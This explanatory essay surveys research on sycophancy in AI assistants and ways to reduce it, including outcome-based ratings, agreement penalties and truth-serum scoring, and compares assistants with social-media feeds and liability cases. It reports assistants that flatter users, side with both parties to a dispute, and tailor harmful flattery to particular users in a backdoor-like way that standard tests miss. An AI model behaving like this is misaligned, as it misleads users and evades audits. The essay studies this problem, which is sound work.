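The request corrected 220 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and caused 100 new ones. It corrected 520 of Llama 4 Scout's and caused 780. The results table shows six models with the request, and all six blamed more people who had done nothing wrong. Three, including GPT-4o, still became slightly more accurate overall, while the other three became less accurate. Facebook faced the same kind of trade-off when it moved the threshold for removing hate speech. The eight-model average also includes Claude and Gemini at their original rates, because none of the six fixes the team tried helped them.

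Instructions worked better on tone than on substance. When told to question people's assumptions, GPT-4o did so more often, but superficially. Asking models to reason step by step made nearly all of them worse. The paper's successor, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also tested rewriting questions in the third person, retraining on pairs of better and worse answers, and using models tuned for truthfulness, with mixed results.

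Retraining has a similar harshness problem. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training the small model Qwen3-8B on preferences inferred from human advice. On open-ended questions, where people sometimes endorse an action and sometimes don't, the model still endorsed 89.4% of actions. On descriptions of harmful behaviour, where the right response was always to criticize, it endorsed only 8.4%. It seems easier to teach a model to disapprove than to teach it when disapproval is appropriate. The paper's own method did significantly better on the harmful behaviour.

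### Rating the advice after seeing what happened

A shopper may be pleased with advice to buy a television and then find that it lacks the feature they needed. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on ratings given after the outcome was known. A language model plays the customer, sees a simulation of what the customer ended up with, and then rates the advice. Because the rating depends on the result, raising false hopes doesn't improve it.

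They tested this on 200 real people, who asked shopping chatbots about products with hidden features. One chatbot had been trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after the outcome. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the shopper's requirement scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the lowest available price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,200 when the cheapest suitable product cost $900 would score 0.75.

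| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

One of the two chatbots left shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing, but both look equally good in the immediate ratings. A launch test like the one OpenAI ran in April 2025 could not have distinguished them.

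This is the most convincing reward change among these experiments, because real people made the decisions and the researchers checked the results. But shopping suits the method unusually well. It is easy to check whether a television has a feature, whereas someone who follows advice to leave a partner may not know for years whether the advice was good, and a simulated outcome would be guesswork. The method also reduced general sycophancy only slightly. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 68.5% in the original model to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%.

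### Penalties for agreeing, and raters with no stake

Another approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with the user. Suppose a reward model gives 1.4 to an answer that repeats a user's mistake and 1.0 to one that corrects it. A penalty of 0.6 for agreement lowers the first to 0.8, so the correction scores higher. Now suppose the user is right, and the reward model gives 1.2 for agreeing and 0.8 for objecting. The same penalty lowers the correct answer to 0.6, so the mistaken objection scores higher. The penalty therefore has to depend on whether the agreement is justified, or the assistant will become contrary.

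*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a correction to the reward and proves that it is the best possible under assumptions that include unlimited data. Nobody has yet trained an assistant with it from start to finish. The paper cites a 2024 study in which penalties lowered sycophancy. It also argues that sycophancy comes from the preferences rather than from the reward model's errors, so a more accurate reward model would reproduce the preference for flattery more closely.

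*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a scoring rule called Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted. The model answers the same question several times and predicts how often each answer will appear. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital. The model predicts that 60% of its answers will say "Sydney", but only 40% do, and the rest say "Canberra". The main part of the score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share, so "Sydney" gets ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and "Canberra" gets ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41.

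The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a model earns less reward on average for repeating the user's view than for giving its own. It doesn't prove that training will converge on honest answers. The method can also reward a wrong answer if it matches the model's own view.

Training can reward the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that such a method improved on a sycophantic baseline by 31.9–46.4%, compared with 15.1–30.4% for one that rewarded only the final answer. Unguided step-by-step reasoning often made sycophancy worse, so the gains depend on which aspects of the reasoning the training rewards.

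A rater who isn't the user has less reason to enjoy the flattery and can see things the user can't. Suppose Leila and Tom each ask an assistant about an argument they had with each other. It tells both of them that they did nothing wrong, and both press thumbs up. A rater who read both conversations would notice the contradiction. *ELEPHANT* tested 1,591 such pairs, in which GPT-4o had rewritten one side of each story, and found that models sided with both parties 48% of the time. *ELEPHANT* used the pairs only to measure sycophancy. As a reward, they would work a little like bridging-based ranking, since an answer would have to hold up from both sides of a dispute.

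### Memory and personal profiles

An assistant can tailor its flattery only if it has information about the person. It usually has little about paid raters, so it can learn only flattery that works on raters in general. A user's earlier conversations provide much more. Williams and colleagues compare tailored flattery to a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. In their experiment, the cue was the user's character, which no attacker had planted.

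They warn that a memory feature could have the same effect, with a user's feedback gradually teaching an assistant to behave harmfully towards that user alone. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they used written profiles rather than a product's memory. OpenAI observed that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, which is closer to real use, but it gave no figures. A straightforward test would be to turn memory on or off for randomly chosen users.

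The experiments also differ on who is at risk. Williams and colleagues assumed a small vulnerable group, while Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering assistant affected people regardless of their personality, age or attitude to AI. Both could be right, since nearly everyone may enjoy being told they won an argument, while few would reward encouragement to take drugs. If so, protecting only users who seem fragile, as ChatGPT's routing of distressed messages does, would miss most everyday flattery.

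### Where assistants differ from feeds

Changing the reward can do more to an assistant than to a feed, because an assistant writes its own answers and a feed only ranks what other people wrote. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, it could only reduce how many people saw angry posts, but a new reward can stop an assistant from producing a kind of answer at all. Moderation is harder for assistants in that each answer may be new, so a company can't apply one decision to thousands of copies, as it can with a viral hoax. But software can check an answer before anyone reads it, whereas a platform may catch a post only after it has spread.

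An assistant adapts during training, so a trial of the finished model includes that adaptation, whereas small tests of a feed miss how publishers adapt to it. This is how Meta's team could find the goodbyes before a wider release, and it's a good reason to expect more from tests of rewards than from tests of feeds. But the model also adapts to any filter used in its training, as the booking chatbot did. It doesn't learn to get past a filter that checks only finished answers and has no effect on training, so moderation is probably safer at that point than in the training data.

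Moderation is weaker for assistants because their conversations are private. Strangers can report a hateful post or attach a note to a false one, but usually the only person who sees an assistant's flattery is the user enjoying it. Reports and community notes can therefore do little about flattery, so more depends on getting the reward right. Outsiders can still put the same questions to many assistants, as Cheng and colleagues did with 11 models, which is easier than reconstructing what 11 feeds show to real people. But such an audit can miss behavior that an assistant shows only to certain users. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users, for example, scored no worse than the original on standard tests.

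Incentives also depend on the source of revenue. A feed funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay. A subscriber pays the same for a short conversation as for a long one, and the company pays for the computing power behind each answer, so subscriptions weaken the incentive to drag out a chat. They don't obviously weaken the incentive to flatter, because the company needs subscribers to renew, and people were more willing to return to the flattering assistant. Someone paying for working code will probably notice bad work sooner than someone seeking reassurance will notice bad advice. If so, commercial pressure for candour is weakest in personal conversations, where sycophancy is also hardest to measure. A free assistant that carries advertising would also earn more by keeping people longer, as a feed does.

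### Juries and addictive design

If users reward flattery, a company that reduces it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Cheng and colleagues argue that this leaves developers little incentive to reduce it. Lawsuits could change that by making a flattering design expensive.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent over the harm that Instagram and YouTube did to a young woman who had used them compulsively since childhood. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and Meta is to pay 70% of the total. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), this was the first time a jury had decided that social media apps should be treated as defective products.

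Her lawyers built the case on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll rather than on what she had watched, because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what their users post. This legal distinction is roughly the same as the one between moderation and the ranking objective. A platform is largely protected if it fails to remove a harmful post, but may not be if it builds a product to keep a child scrolling.

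The verdict isn't final. The judge refused in early June to overturn it or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Google said it would appeal too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", and Google says that YouTube isn't a social media site. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate case about failing to protect children's safety and mental health. Meta is contesting that verdict as well.

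Six million dollars means little to companies worth trillions. The larger threat is that the Los Angeles verdict could influence thousands of similar pending cases.

OpenAI faces lawsuits over a teenager's suicide and other deaths, and Yang and colleagues link such cases to sycophancy. The closest argument to the one in Los Angeles would be that a company trained its assistant on approval, or chose a version because people came back to it, while knowing that this encouraged flattery. Section 230 might protect an assistant maker less than it protects Facebook, because no third party wrote the answers, but the verdicts against Meta and Google don't settle that. Causation would be disputed in both kinds of case, though a jury can at least read what an assistant told someone, while the harm from infinite scroll can't be traced to a particular moment.
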